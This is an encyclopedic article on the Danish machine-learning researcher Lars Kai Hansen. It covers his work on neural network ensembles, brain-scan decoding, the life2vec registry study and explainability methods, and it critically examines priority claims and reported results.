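# Lars Kai Hansen: career, research and public views on AI

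## From physics to neural networks and brain scans

Lars Kai Hansen is a Danish physicist who became a professor of machine learning at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), where he heads the Section for Cognitive Systems. His early work dealt with ensembles, which combine the answers of separately trained neural networks by vote. It also included models that infer from a brain scan what a person was doing.

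Hansen took his MSc and PhD in physics at the University of Copenhagen and has worked at DTU since 1990, according to his DTU profile page. DTU also lists the doctorate as a lic.scient., an older Danish degree at PhD level. His paper on ensembles appeared in 1990. That paper and the brain-scan studies that followed both deal with generalisation, meaning how well a trained model does on data it has not seen.

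### Neural networks and the physicists

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit, or model neuron, multiplies every incoming number x by a weight w, adds up the products, subtracts a threshold w₀ and passes the total z through a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − w₀, and output = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the common layered design, the input numbers feed a layer of "hidden" units, which feed the output units. What the network computes depends on its weights, and training is the search for good ones.

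Benny Lautrup explained that search to readers of the Danish physics magazine Kvant in *Introduktion til Neurale Netværk* (1993). Lautrup was a theoretical physicist at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen and led CONNECT, the Danish research centre for neural networks. The training algorithm starts from examples with known answers. For each example, it squares the difference between the network's output and the right answer, then changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces this error fastest. The change in each weight is the product of a small step size (typically 0.01 to 0.1), the error at the unit where the connection ends, and the activity at the unit where it starts. Hidden units have no known right answer, so the algorithm computes an effective error for them by sending the output errors back through the weights, which is why the method is called backpropagation.

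A low error on the training examples does not guarantee a low error on new ones. Lautrup illustrated this with a network that predicted the number of sunspots in a year from the numbers in the previous twelve years. Claus Svarer, who later worked with Hansen on brain scans, trained it on the years 1700 to 1920 and tested it on two later periods. The error on the later years was lowest after about 40 passes through the training data and then began to rise. The network had more free weights than it needed to capture the regularities in the sunspot record, and further training fitted the extra weights to chance variations in the training years.

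Two remedies are to stop training early and to prune weights that contribute little. Pruning brought the sunspot network down to 15 parameters. When examples are too scarce to set any aside for testing, an older formula by the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike estimates the error on new data by multiplying the training error by (P + D)/(P − D), where P is the number of examples and D the number of parameters. With 200 examples, the expected error on new data is three times the training error for a network with 100 parameters, but about 1.16 times for one with 15.

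Interest in neural networks collapsed after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised the perceptron, an early learning machine that could perform only a small share of all logical functions. According to Lautrup, their influence largely cut off funding. Interest revived between 1982 and 1985 with new training algorithms and the work of the physicist John Hopfield. Hopfield's network resembled a magnet in that its many two-state units influence one another until the network settles into a stable pattern, which can serve as a stored memory. Such systems interested physicists because statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of a gas or a magnet from its many particles, already provided the mathematics for them. In a later article in the same issue as Lautrup's, John Hertz described how neuroscientists were borrowing from this theory and from the theory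 of dynamical systems.

Lautrup suggested that a "complementarity principle", similar to Niels Bohr's, might prevent researchers from tracing a memory to individual synapses without destroying the memory, and that mathematical models were useful partly for this reason. CONNECT later helped fund Hansen's brain-scan research.

### Letting networks vote

Overtraining and pruning concern a single network. In *Neural Network Ensembles* (1990), Hansen and Peter Salamon, a mathematician at San Diego State University, also studied groups of networks. They used cross-validation to choose a network's settings and architecture, judging each candidate on examples held back from its training. They then showed that an ensemble of similar networks could reduce the remaining generalisation error.

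The method relies on the fact that networks trained from different random starting weights can reach different solutions. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, which usually has many local minima in a network with hidden units, and separate runs can end in different ones. Two networks may therefore both handle the training examples well but disagree about new cases, because the examples don't determine the answers there. If the networks err on different cases, a majority vote can be more accurate than any one of them.

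Suppose that N networks, with N odd, answer a question with two possible answers, that each is wrong with probability p, and that their errors are independent. The chance that exactly k of them are wrong is C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k), where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k networks out of N. The majority is wrong when more than half the networks are, so its error rate is the sum of these terms:

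P(majority wrong) = Σ C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k), for k from (N + 1)/2 to N

If p = 0.3, exactly two of three networks are wrong with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The vote therefore errs 21.6% of the time, compared with 30% for one network. With eleven networks, it errs about 7.8% of the time.

| Networks | p = 0.3, independent errors | p = 0.3, error correlation 0.5 | p = 0.6, independent errors |
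|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 25.8% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 23.2% | 68.3% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 18.9% | 75.3% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 16.3% | 82.6% |

The assumption of independence is weak because networks of the same design that learn from the same data tend to get the same cases wrong. The third column of the table comes from a simple model of this. On a random half of the questions, all the networks give one common answer, which is wrong with probability 0.3, and on the other half they err independently. Eleven networks then reduce the error only to 18.9%, and adding more cannot bring it below 15%, the share of questions on which the common answer is wrong.

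Uneven difficulty has a similar effect. If three quarters of cases are easy, with a 10% chance of error for each network, and a quarter are hard, with a 90% chance, the average error is again 30%. A majority vote of eleven networks is almost always right on the easy cases and almost always wrong on the hard ones, so the ensemble errs about 25% of the time.

In the hard cases, p exceeds 0.5, so each voter is wrong more often than right. Voting amplifies that tendency, and adding voters makes the majority worse, as the table's last column shows. At exactly 0.5, voting changes nothing. When there are more than two possible answers and the ensemble picks the most common one, voting can still help with p somewhat above 0.5, because the wrong votes may scatter over several answers while the right votes agree.

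An ensemble's performance therefore depends on how much its members differ as well as on how good each one is. Different starting weights create some variety. Bagging, which the statistician Leo Breiman published in 1996, adds more by training each member on a different random resample of the data. A narrow majority in the members' vote also indicates a doubtful answer. Hansen later worked on models that give no answer when uncertainty is high.

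### Predicting a brain state from a scan

In the 1990s Hansen turned to brain scans, where overtraining was a far greater danger than with sunspot data. Positron emission tomography (PET) follows a radioactive tracer through the brain, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen. Both methods produce a three-dimensional image made up of small cubes called voxels and respond to blood flow or oxygen, which rises where nerve cells are active.

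Researchers can relate such images to behaviour by predicting the scan from the task or by predicting the task from the scan, which is called brain-state decoding. Hansen took the second approach with a group from DTU, Lautrup's institute, the Copenhagen University Hospital and the PET centre at the veterans' hospital in Minneapolis, where Stephen Strother worked. In 1994 Lautrup, Hansen, Strother and three colleagues presented their PET work at a workshop in Jülich, Germany, under the title *Massive Weight Sharing: A Cure for Extremely Ill-posed Problems*.

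*Nonlinear versus Linear Models in Functional Neuroimaging* (Mørch, Hansen and colleagues, 1997) describes brain scans with more than 40,000 voxels each, in datasets of at most a few hundred scans. A model with one weight per voxel therefore has over a hundred times as many unknowns as examples. Infinitely many settings of the weights will sort the available scans perfectly, including settings that rely on pure noise, and there is no way to choose among them using the training data alone.

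The remedy works because there are far fewer scans than dimensions. Just as two arrows from a common origin always lie in one plane, even in three-dimensional space, 240 scans in a 40,000-dimensional space lie in a subspace of at most 240 dimensions. The data contain no information about directions outside that subspace, so Mørch and colleagues described each scan by its coordinates within it. They did this using singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the main patterns of variation in a set of images. This reduced each scan from 40,000 numbers to a few hundred without losing any information in the data.

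Backpropagation also keeps weight changes within the subspace spanned by the training scans, because each training step changes the weights into a hidden unit by a multiple of the scan the network has just received. The total change is always a weighted sum of the training scans, so a unit's 40,000 weights depend on a few hundred shared coefficients. Any part of the starting weights outside the subspace stays the same.

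This step reduces the risk of overtraining but does not eliminate it, because there are still about as many coordinates as scans. The remaining decision is which model to use. A flexible model can fit complicated patterns that a rigid one may miss, but it needs more examples to learn them. Mørch and colleagues predicted that the rigid model would perform better on small data sets and the flexible one on large ones, with a "generalization crossover" in between.

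They tested this on a simple finger movement. For the PET data, 30 people had eight scans each, 240 in all. The participants lay with their eyes covered and alternated between resting and touching their left thumb to each finger in turn, once a second, in time with a sound. Each 90-second scan followed an injection of water containing radioactive oxygen. For the fMRI data, one person did a similar task in eight three-minute runs. Each run consisted of 24 scans at rest, 24 during movement and 24 at rest again, for a total of 576 scans across the eight runs.

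The models had to classify each scan by whether the person was moving or resting. A model that labelled every scan "rest" would be wrong on half of the PET scans and a third of the fMRI scans. The rigid model was Fisher's linear discriminant, which finds the direction in which the averages of the two groups lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each group, and the flexible one was a neural network. Mørch and colleagues randomly set aside 100 PET scans and 200 fMRI scans for testing. They drew training sets of increasing size from the remaining scans, with 25 random draws per size for PET and 20 for fMRI, and trained both kinds of model on every draw.

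Both models improved with more examples, and their curves crossed as predicted on both the PET and fMRI data. On the PET data, the linear model made fewer errors up to about 60 training scans. Beyond that, the network did better and levelled off at a lower error. Hansen, then an associate professor, supervised Mørch's doctoral thesis, *A Multivariate Approach to Functional Neuro Modeling* (1998). In it, Mørch concluded that no single model is best for every data set, and that a model's flexibility should match the complexity and amount of the data. Mørch added that few researchers, if any, had applied the theory of generalisation to models of brain function before.

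The researchers computed the subspace from all the scans, including the test scans, and warned that the error rates therefore did not show how well a model would do on people outside the study. The random split also allowed scans of one person to fall in both the training and test sets. The fMRI scans were taken every two and a half seconds, but the blood response to a movement takes several seconds to rise and fall, so a test scan could have a near-copy in the training set. For this reason, Brodersen (2011), in a later lecture on such methods, *Multivariate analyses & decoding*, advised researchers to leave the neighbours of a test trial out of the training data. The reported errors are probably somewhat too low as estimates for new people or new sessions. The comparison between the two models is less affected, because both were tested on the same scans.

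Kjems, Hansen and Strother showed in *Generalizable Singular Value Decomposition for Ill-posed Datasets* (2000) that computing the subspace from the training scans alone makes new scans look systematically weaker when projected onto it. The training scans fit entirely inside the subspace, but new scans fit only in part. A classifier tuned to the training scans is therefore applied to test data on a different scale.

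### The claims to have been first

DTU credits Hansen with "the introduction of ensemble methods" in 1990 and with the first decoding of brain states from PET scans in 1994 and from fMRI scans in 1997.

The claim about ensembles is too broad. The voting formula goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who applied the same reasoning to juries and assemblies in 1785. Nils Nilsson's 1965 textbook *Learning Machines* described committees of simple threshold units that decide by majority, and Belur Dasarathy and Belur Sheela published a design for a composite classifier in 1979. Douglas Reilly and colleagues described a system made of several neural networks in 1987. Engineers had also long used votes among redundant components to guard against failure, and Hansen and Salamon listed "fault tolerant computing" among the keywords of their 1990 paper. That same year, Robert Schapire proved that many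 classifiers, each only slightly better than chance, can combine into a highly accurate one, which led to the method called boosting.

Hansen and Salamon gave neural network researchers a clear reason to keep several similar networks instead of picking the best one. Later researchers commonly trace the study of neural network ensembles to their paper.

For decoding, the answer depends on what counts as a brain state. *Diagnosis and modelling of Alzheimer's disease through neural network analyses of PET studies* (1990), published four years before the Jülich workshop, describes a neural network trained to tell PET scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people. This is prediction from a brain scan, but it sorts people by illness rather than identifying what a person is doing at a given moment. Emanuel Donchin and Lawrence Farwell did something closer to decoding in 1988, when they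 let people spell words through electrodes on the scalp (EEG), though DTU's claim covers only PET and fMRI. The date for fMRI could move back a little, since *Visualization and Analysis of 3D Functional Brain Images* (1996), a master's thesis from Hansen's department, lists both "fMRI" and "brain state prediction" as keywords.

Neuroscientists more often start the story with a 2001 paper in Science by James Haxby and colleagues, who identified from fMRI patterns which category of object, such as faces, houses or shoes, a person was looking at. In a 2006 review, Norman, Polyn and colleagues, including Haxby, described the use of pattern classifiers on fMRI data as recent. On dates alone, Hansen's group preceded Haxby's 2001 paper by four years with fMRI and seven with PET. Brodersen, an outside researcher then in Zurich, recognised this earlier work when he opened the 2011 lecture with the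 Jülich paper and Haxby's as two examples of why one should analyse many voxels together.

Hansen and his colleagues chose an easy distinction, finger movement against rest, because they wanted to measure how a model's errors depend on its flexibility and on the number of scans. Haxby's group wanted to know how the visual cortex represents objects. They showed that the pattern of activity across many voxels carries information about an object's category even outside the region that responds most strongly to that category. This was a finding about the brain, which helps explain why neuroscientists cite it as the beginning of decoding. DTU's claim to have been the first to decode PET and fMRI scans still holds against the work usually cited, provided that decoding means distinguishing one momentary brain state from another.

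## Leading Cognitive Systems at DTU and a part of the Pioneer Centre for AI

Hansen was still an associate professor when he supervised Mørch's thesis in 1998. By May 2011 he had become Professor of Informatics and Mathematical Modelling at DTU, according to *Cátedras de Excelencia. Entrevista a Lars Kai Hansen* (2011), an interview that Universidad Carlos III de Madrid recorded during his stay there.

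According to a UC3M profile, he also co-founded the Danish research centre for neural networks and the Center for Integrated Molecular Brain Imaging, where he was a principal investigator. He headed DTU's THOR Center for Neuroinformatics when the profile was written.

As of late 2026, Hansen still heads the Section for Cognitive Systems in DTU Compute, the university's department of applied mathematics and computer science. He also co-leads one of the seven research groups in the Pioneer Centre for AI and chairs the Danish Data Science Academy, a national network that funds and trains data scientists. His current term as chair runs until December 2026, according to the academy's *Meet.The.Organisation*.

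### The Section for Cognitive Systems

The section studies how both machines and people process information. DTU Compute (2026) divides its research into five areas:

- Statistical machine learning, which includes work on missing data and on the geometry of latent spaces, the internal numerical representations that networks compute from their inputs.
- Neurotechnology, which continues Hansen's work on brain-state decoding. Its researchers now concentrate on EEG and take ideas from large language models.
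- Cognitive science, with experiments on perception and social interaction. Some record EEG from two people at once while they interact.
- Human-computer interaction, which deals with the signals that people and intelligent systems exchange, such as sound, video and physiological measurements.
- Computational social science, which uses very large behavioural data sets to study subjects such as sleep, mobility, epidemics and social media.

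Danish public and private foundations and the European Union pay for the research. In January 2026 the section's active grants included a consolidator grant from the European Research Council and seven grants from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, one of Denmark's largest private funders of science.

DTU Compute credits the section's faculty, alumni and students with taking part in several start-ups, including Spectral Experience, BrainCapture, Raffle, Corti and Alvenir. It names no founders, so the list is not evidence that Hansen himself was involved in any of them. Ole Winther, a professor in the section, co-founded Raffle, which makes search software for companies, and FindZebra, a search engine for rare diseases, according to EML Munich's *Ole Winther*.

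DTU Compute counts the EurIPS conference among the section's services to the research community. NeurIPS, the best-known AI conference, takes place in North America, and EurIPS let researchers present their NeurIPS papers in Copenhagen in the same week of December 2025. *AI researchers flock to Copenhagen* (Kokkegård, 2025) reports that it drew about 2,000 participants from 56 countries. The DTU professors Søren Hauberg and Aasa Feragen obtained approval from the NeurIPS organisation in the summer and planned the event with colleagues from several Danish universities. Hauberg chaired it, and *DTU continues mapping of AI's working method* (DTU Compute, 2022) places him in the Section for Cognitive Systems. Kokkegård does not name Hansen among the organisers.

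Hansen's role in the Danish Data Science Academy is much clearer, as he chairs the board that sets its strategy and gives final approval to its funding decisions. The section hosts DTU's part of the academy, and the founding grant of DKK 184.3 million for 2021 to 2026 is in his name. The Novo Nordisk Foundation gave DKK 152.5 million of it and the Villum Foundation gave the rest, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *The Danish Data Science Academy*. About two thirds of the budget was for PhD and postdoctoral fellowships, and the remainder was for courses, events and running costs.

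Hansen welcomed the academy's renewed funding for 2027 to 2031 in DTU's *DDSA receives DKK 75 million from the Novo Nordisk Foundation* (2026). The grant is about half what the foundation gave for the first period, and the academy plans to raise more money elsewhere.

### How the Pioneer Centre works

The Pioneer Centre for AI opened in Copenhagen at the end of 2021 with DKK 352.4 million (about €47 million) in funding until 2034, an average of about DKK 27 million a year for all its groups. The University of Copenhagen's computer science department hosts the centre, and DTU, the IT University of Copenhagen, Aalborg University and Aarhus University help lead it. Its director is Serge Belongie, previously a professor at Cornell University and an associate dean at Cornell Tech, according to the Danish National Research Foundation's *Pioneer Center for Artificial Intelligence*.

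The centre organises its basic research into seven "collaboratories". Each has a research theme, two or three principal investigators from the participating universities, and PhD students and postdocs. Their projects are meant to serve ten areas of society, including health, climate, education and crisis response, and a national advisory board of practitioners advises on real uses of AI. The current leaders, as listed by the Pioneer Centre for AI, are:

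| Collaboratory | Leaders |
|---|---|
| Signals and Decoding | Lars Kai Hansen, Zheng-Hua Tan |
| Networks and Graphs | Roberta Sinatra, Sune Lehmann Jørgensen |
| Speech and Language | Isabelle Augenstein, Christian Hardmeier |
| Learning Theory and Optimisation | Christian Igel, Ole Winther |
| Causality and Explainability | Sebastian Weichwald, Aasa Feragen, Ira Assent |
| Extended Reality | Kasper Hornbæk, Dan Witzner Hansen, Hans Gellersen |
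| Fine-Grained Analysis | Mads Nielsen, Thomas Moeslund |

As a principal investigator, Hansen leads one theme jointly with Tan, of Aalborg University. Belongie runs the whole centre. The papers that the Pioneer Centre lists under Hansen's name go well beyond signals and cover audiovisual speech, the wiring of the cortex and quantum computing. The list also includes a paper on predicting events in people's lives, which drew far more public attention than the others.

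### life2vec: predicting events from registry data

Denmark keeps detailed registers of its six million residents' jobs, incomes, addresses and hospital visits. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) treated these records as a kind of text and trained a transformer on them, the type of network behind modern language models. They called the model life2vec and described it in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, which appeared online in December 2023.

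They used records from 2008 to 2015 for 3,252,086 people who were between 25 and 70 at the end of that period. They turned each event into a short "sentence" built from a vocabulary of about 2,000 tokens. A salary payment has tokens for the job, industry, municipality and income level (one of 100). A hospital visit has tokens for the diagnosis and type of admission. The model also receives the date of each event and the person's age.

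Training has two stages. Savcisens and colleagues described the first in a June 2023 preprint. In this stage, the model learns to fill in hidden tokens and to judge whether events are in the right order, which gives every token a position in a 280-dimensional latent space. The model starts with no information that the income tokens form a scale, but after training they were ordered from lowest to highest. In the second stage, the researchers train the model on a particular question, and it condenses each person's history into a single vector from which it predicts the answer.

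The main task was to predict whether a person would die within four years of 1 January 2016. Savcisens and colleagues limited this test to people aged 35 to 65, for whom death is hard to predict. They scored the model with a corrected Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. life2vec scored 0.41, 11% better than the comparison models, which ranged from a life table based only on age and sex to a recurrent neural network, an older design for sequences. life2vec did better for women and for younger people, and it improved as the researchers added more kinds of data.

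News reports mostly quoted another figure, 78.8% accuracy. The Social Complexity Lab (2023), the research group behind the model, explained that this figure comes from a balanced test, in which half the people died and half survived. In the real population of that age, more than 95% survived, so a model that always predicted survival would be over 95% accurate but useless. On the balanced test, it would be 50% accurate, the same as guessing.

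A model's accuracy on a balanced test can be misleading about what its prediction means for one person. Suppose that 5,000 out of 100,000 people die, and that the model is right about 78.8% of both those who die and those who survive. It flags 3,940 people who die and 20,140 who survive, so only about one in six of the people it flags will die. A model that recognised 65% of the deaths and 92.6% of the survivors would have the same accuracy on the balanced test, but nearly a third of the people it flagged would die.

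Outside experts were cautious for similar reasons. In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik called the approach new and exciting but said it was hard to tell how well the model does relative to reality. Michael Ludkovski, who works on actuarial science, noted that actuaries give people a risk score with its uncertainty, whereas life2vec sorts them into dead or alive. Brixen (2023) was less careful in DTU's own news article, *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives*, writing that such models can "even estimate the time of death". The Social Complexity Lab rejected that reading because the model does not predict a date of death or an age at death.

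The results on personality were weaker. The researchers had questionnaire answers from 9,794 people and tried to predict how strongly each person agreed, on a five-point scale, with ten statements about extraversion. life2vec was significantly better than the recurrent network on only four of the ten. On one of the other six, the recurrent network beat chance but life2vec did not. The paper's case for life2vec therefore depends less on accuracy than on its general latent space, which researchers can study and reuse for other questions.

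To examine it, they found the direction in the space that separates people with some attribute from a random group, then checked how moving in that direction changed the prediction. High income and a managerial job moved predictions towards survival, while being male, being a skilled worker and having a psychiatric diagnosis moved them towards death. These are associations, and the researchers proposed combining the model with separate methods for studying causes.

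Savcisens and colleagues listed further limits. The data cover only eight years and contain little about people without a salary or without contact with the health services. Nobody had tested how well the findings apply to other countries. The researchers described life2vec as a research prototype that would need an audit for fairness and explainability before it could inform public policy. The rules for the data forbid using life2vec for decisions about individuals, and the Social Complexity Lab added that insurers should never use it, because insurance depends on people sharing risks that nobody can foresee.

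Hansen is the third of eight authors. The first is Germans Savcisens, then a PhD candidate at DTU, and the last is Sune Lehmann, the DTU professor who led the study and spoke for it in public. life2vec is therefore better described as a project of Lehmann's group to which Hansen contributed than as Hansen's own model. Research has since moved on to the order and timing of life events. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model trained on data from long-running surveys. The model correctly predicted both the type of a person's next life event and the age at which it happened in 35.3% of cases, about three times the rate of the closest deep-learning comparison.

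### Collaborators, students and alumni

Hansen worked with Peter Salamon on ensembles, then with Stephen Strother and others on brain scans. His co-authors on more recent work about how brain regions connect include Morten Mørup, Mikkel Schmidt, Kristoffer Madsen and Hartwig Siebner. He has studied audiovisual speech with Torsten Dau and Jens Hjortkjær.

Hansen and Finn Årup Nielsen, a DTU colleague who built a widely used word list for measuring emotion in text, studied how emotional content affects the spread of messages on Twitter. Hansen has also worked with Lenka Tětková on the stability of explanations of image classifiers, and her *Teaching philosophy* lists bachelor's and master's theses that they supervised together.

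DTU lists four doctoral projects under Hansen's supervision that run beyond 2026. He is the main supervisor of P. C. Højbjerg, until February 2028, and of A. G. Madsen, until August 2027. Madsen's other supervisor is Sebastian Weichwald, who co-leads the Pioneer Centre's group on causality and explainability. Hansen also co-supervises R. Ø. Aagaard and William Lehn-Schiøler, whose subject is explainable AI that detects epileptic seizures in EEG. Hansen and Tan supervised a fifth student, L. Skerath, whose term ended in August 2026.

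In *Hvad er kunstig intelligens?* ("What is artificial intelligence?"), a set of slides for a committee of the Danish parliament, Hansen (2018) described DTU as a "talent factory". His examples included Carl Edward Rasmussen, a professor at Cambridge; Joaquin Candela, then director of applied machine learning at Facebook; and Lars Maaløe of Corti. Hansen presented them as people who had come through DTU, without claiming them as his own students. According to the slides, about 100 students a year took machine learning in the 2000s, and more than 900 took the introductory course by 2018.

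### Honours

From February to July 2011, Hansen held the Cátedra de Excelencia (Chair of Excellence), a visiting professorship at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. He was based in the department of signal and communications theory, with a project on modelling how people make decisions and how predictable they are. The stay also led to papers with Spanish colleagues, including one with P. Garcia-Moreno and Antonio Artés-Rodríguez that proposed a correction for the mismatch in scale between training and test data that Kjems, Hansen and Strother had described in 2000. That paper won a prize for the best student paper from the Spanish section of the IEEE, the engineers' association.

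In 2022 Hansen received a Distinguished Investigator grant, a competitive research grant that the Novo Nordisk Foundation gives to established professors for new ideas in data science. His project, *Cognitive spaces*, aims to make algorithms explainable in terms that their users understand. For scale, two grants in the same category in 2020 were worth DKK 8.2 million and DKK 8.4 million, according to the foundation's *Eight Investigator grants will enable creative brains to advance data science research* (2020).

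## Research on explaining what networks have learned

Hansen's brain-scan models could distinguish finger movement from rest, but such models are of little scientific use to neuroscientists unless they also show which brain regions they relied on. This need led Hansen to work on explainability, the study of methods that show people what a model has learned or why it gave a particular answer. In 2019 he co-edited the book *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* with Wojciech Samek, Grégoire Montavon, Andrea Vedaldi and Klaus-Robert Müller.

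Much of his recent work belongs to the "Cognitive spaces" project, for which he received the 2022 grant. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, researchers have put more effort into working out what happens inside networks than into communicating what they find. The project aims to put explanations into users' own terms by matching what a network has learned to knowledge graphs, which are formal maps of how human concepts relate. Its main test case is EEG, and one of its goals is to caption brainwaves in real time.

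### Attributions that highlight the wrong region

An attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to a model's answer. For a brain scan, the scores form a map of important regions. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen tried to correct a common error in such maps. A model might detect epilepsy from seizure activity in one region and sharpen its prediction by subtracting background noise from an unaffected region. Common attribution methods may then highlight both regions, although only the first is related to the disease.

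Statisticians call the noise measurement a suppressor variable. In the simplest case, one channel records a signal s plus noise d, and another records only the noise:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, and model output = x₁ − x₂ = s

The model recovers the signal perfectly with the weights (1, −1). x₂ contains no information about the signal, yet the size of the weights makes the two channels look equally important.

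In 2014 Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed multiplying the weights of a linear model by the covariance matrix of the data, which records how the inputs vary together. If s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1, then x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The corrected scores are:

(2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

These scores measure how much each channel varies with the model's output, and x₂ now gets zero.

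Whether the original −1 was wrong depends on the purpose of the explanation. The model does use x₂, and an engineer would want to know that a fault in that channel would spoil the output. A neuroscientist looking for the source of the signal needs the corrected scores. Gjølbye and colleagues adopted the neuroscientist's criterion, under which a feature is important only if it depends statistically on what is being predicted.

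A non-linear network has no single set of weights to correct, so their method, PatternLocal, explains one input at a time. It starts from an existing technique such as LIME, which hides random parts of an image, records how the network's output changes and fits a linear model to the results. PatternLocal then applies this linear model to real training examples, giving more influence to those that resemble the image, and computes how each feature xⱼ varies with the linear model's output ỹ:

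score of feature j = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

The constant λ keeps the estimate stable when there are few examples. The formula uses ỹ instead of the true labels because scores based on the labels would explain the task rather than the network.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrated the method with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the right answer depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. At the point (2, 1, 0), the slopes of this function are (1, 2, 1), so an ordinary local explanation gives x₃, which is pure noise, the same importance as x₁. If s₁, s₂ and d each have a variance of 1, multiplying the slopes by the covariance matrix of the inputs gives (1, 2, 0). The exact zero for x₃ requires the covariance of the whole dataset. Giving nearby examples more influence changes the covariance somewhat,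 and in their simulation the score for x₃ was almost zero.

They then tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which they knew the important pixels. One benchmark, XAI-TRIS, consists of T- and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels vary together, which creates suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of the two shapes and when the shapes moved and rotated. With moving shapes on smoothed noise, however, two simple edge filters did as well or better. Edge filters don't use the network, so a method can score well on this benchmark by finding the shapes without explaining the network.

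The other benchmark used MRI slices of real brains with artificial lesions. Lower is better for both measures in the table. "Distance" is how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image. "Outside" is the share of importance outside the lesions.

| Method | Distance, all regions | Outside, all regions | Distance, top regions | Outside, top regions |
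|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 96.9% | 0.102 | 82.7% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97.1% | 0.196 | 97.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89.4% | 0.166 | 53.8% |
| Sobel edge filter | 0.137 | 95.0% | 0.276 | 100.0% |

When Gjølbye and colleagues counted every region, PatternLocal did better than LIME but worse than the seven other methods. When they counted only regions with an importance above 0.9, PatternLocal had the lowest distance. Even with this cutoff, about 83% of its importance lay outside the lesions, partly because it scores whole patches of the image, whose borders do not follow the lesions. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity as a blank image gradually changes into the real one, placed more of its importance inside the lesions on average but varied greatly from slice to slice. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms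 existing methods" on both benchmarks is therefore too strong.

PatternLocal also needs training examples that resemble the input and line up with it, as standardised medical scans do. Ordinary photographs often don't.

### Concepts as convex regions

People don't usually think in pixels or voxels, so the Cognitive spaces project also looks for human-like concepts in a network's latent space. It draws on the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed that natural concepts, which people learn without much instruction, form convex regions in a mental space. A region is convex if everything between any two of its points also belongs to it.

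In *Spaces in the Brain* (2016), Balkenius and Gärdenfors gave colours, tastes and vowels as examples. If two shades are both red, the shades between them are red too, so red is a convex region. Convexity makes concepts easier to learn, because anything that lies between known examples of a concept also belongs to it. Convex regions also arise when people sort things by their closeness to a typical example.

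Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested whether the classes that a network recognises are convex in its latent space. Hansen was the last of the eight authors. They used two definitions. Under the Euclidean one, a region is convex if, for any two of its points x and y, it also contains every point on the straight line between them:

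z = t·x + (1 − t)·y, for every t from 0 to 1

To score a class in a given layer, they drew pairs of examples from the class and took ten evenly spaced points on the line between the two examples' representations. They fed each point through the remaining layers. The pair's score is the share of these points that the network assigns to the class.

A straight line can pass through parts of latent space where no real data lie, so the other definition uses paths between data points. Tětková and colleagues linked each data point to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path along these links between two examples of a class. The pair's graph score is the share of intermediate points on that path that belong to the class. Directly linked pairs score 1, and pairs with no path between them score 0. Averaging over pairs and classes gives one number per layer.

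For both measures, a class consists of the examples that the network assigns to it, correctly or not. Classes in the last layer are therefore always perfectly convex in the Euclidean sense, because the final classification step separates them with flat boundaries. Only the scores for earlier layers show something about what the network has learned.

The networks had first gone through pretraining on data without labels. Tětková and colleagues measured convexity at that stage and again after fine-tuning, in which each network learned to sort labelled examples from one of five domains:

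| Domain | Examples | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet photographs | 1,000 |
| Human activity | Wrist movements of 152 people | 4 |
| Audio | Spoken digits | 10 |
| Text | Newsgroup posts | 20 |
| Medical images | Blood cells | 8 |

In every domain, convexity was well above the level for randomly assigned labels, and fine-tuning generally raised it further. Classes that were more convex before fine-tuning tended to have higher recall afterwards, meaning the network recognised a larger share of their examples. The correlation was 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score, each with a margin of 0.06.

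Tětková and colleagues called this a strong association, but correlations of that size account for only about 5% to 6% of the variation in recall. They also pooled classes from all five domains, although the scores depend on the number of classes and examples and are not directly comparable between domains. Some classes may be easier than others, which could make them both more convex before fine-tuning and easier to recognise after it.

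Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2025) published a journal version under the same title in Nature Communications. DTU's news article about it, *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), presents greater convexity as a direct guide to how well a model will learn a specialist task. The correlations from 2023 show only a weak tendency in that direction.

A convex region may not match the way people group things. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024) compares the two using an odd-one-out test, in which people saw three pictures of objects and chose the one that differed most. The network's choice is the picture left after pairing the two with the most similar representations. Guessing would match the human choice a third of the time, and people agree with one another 67% of the time.

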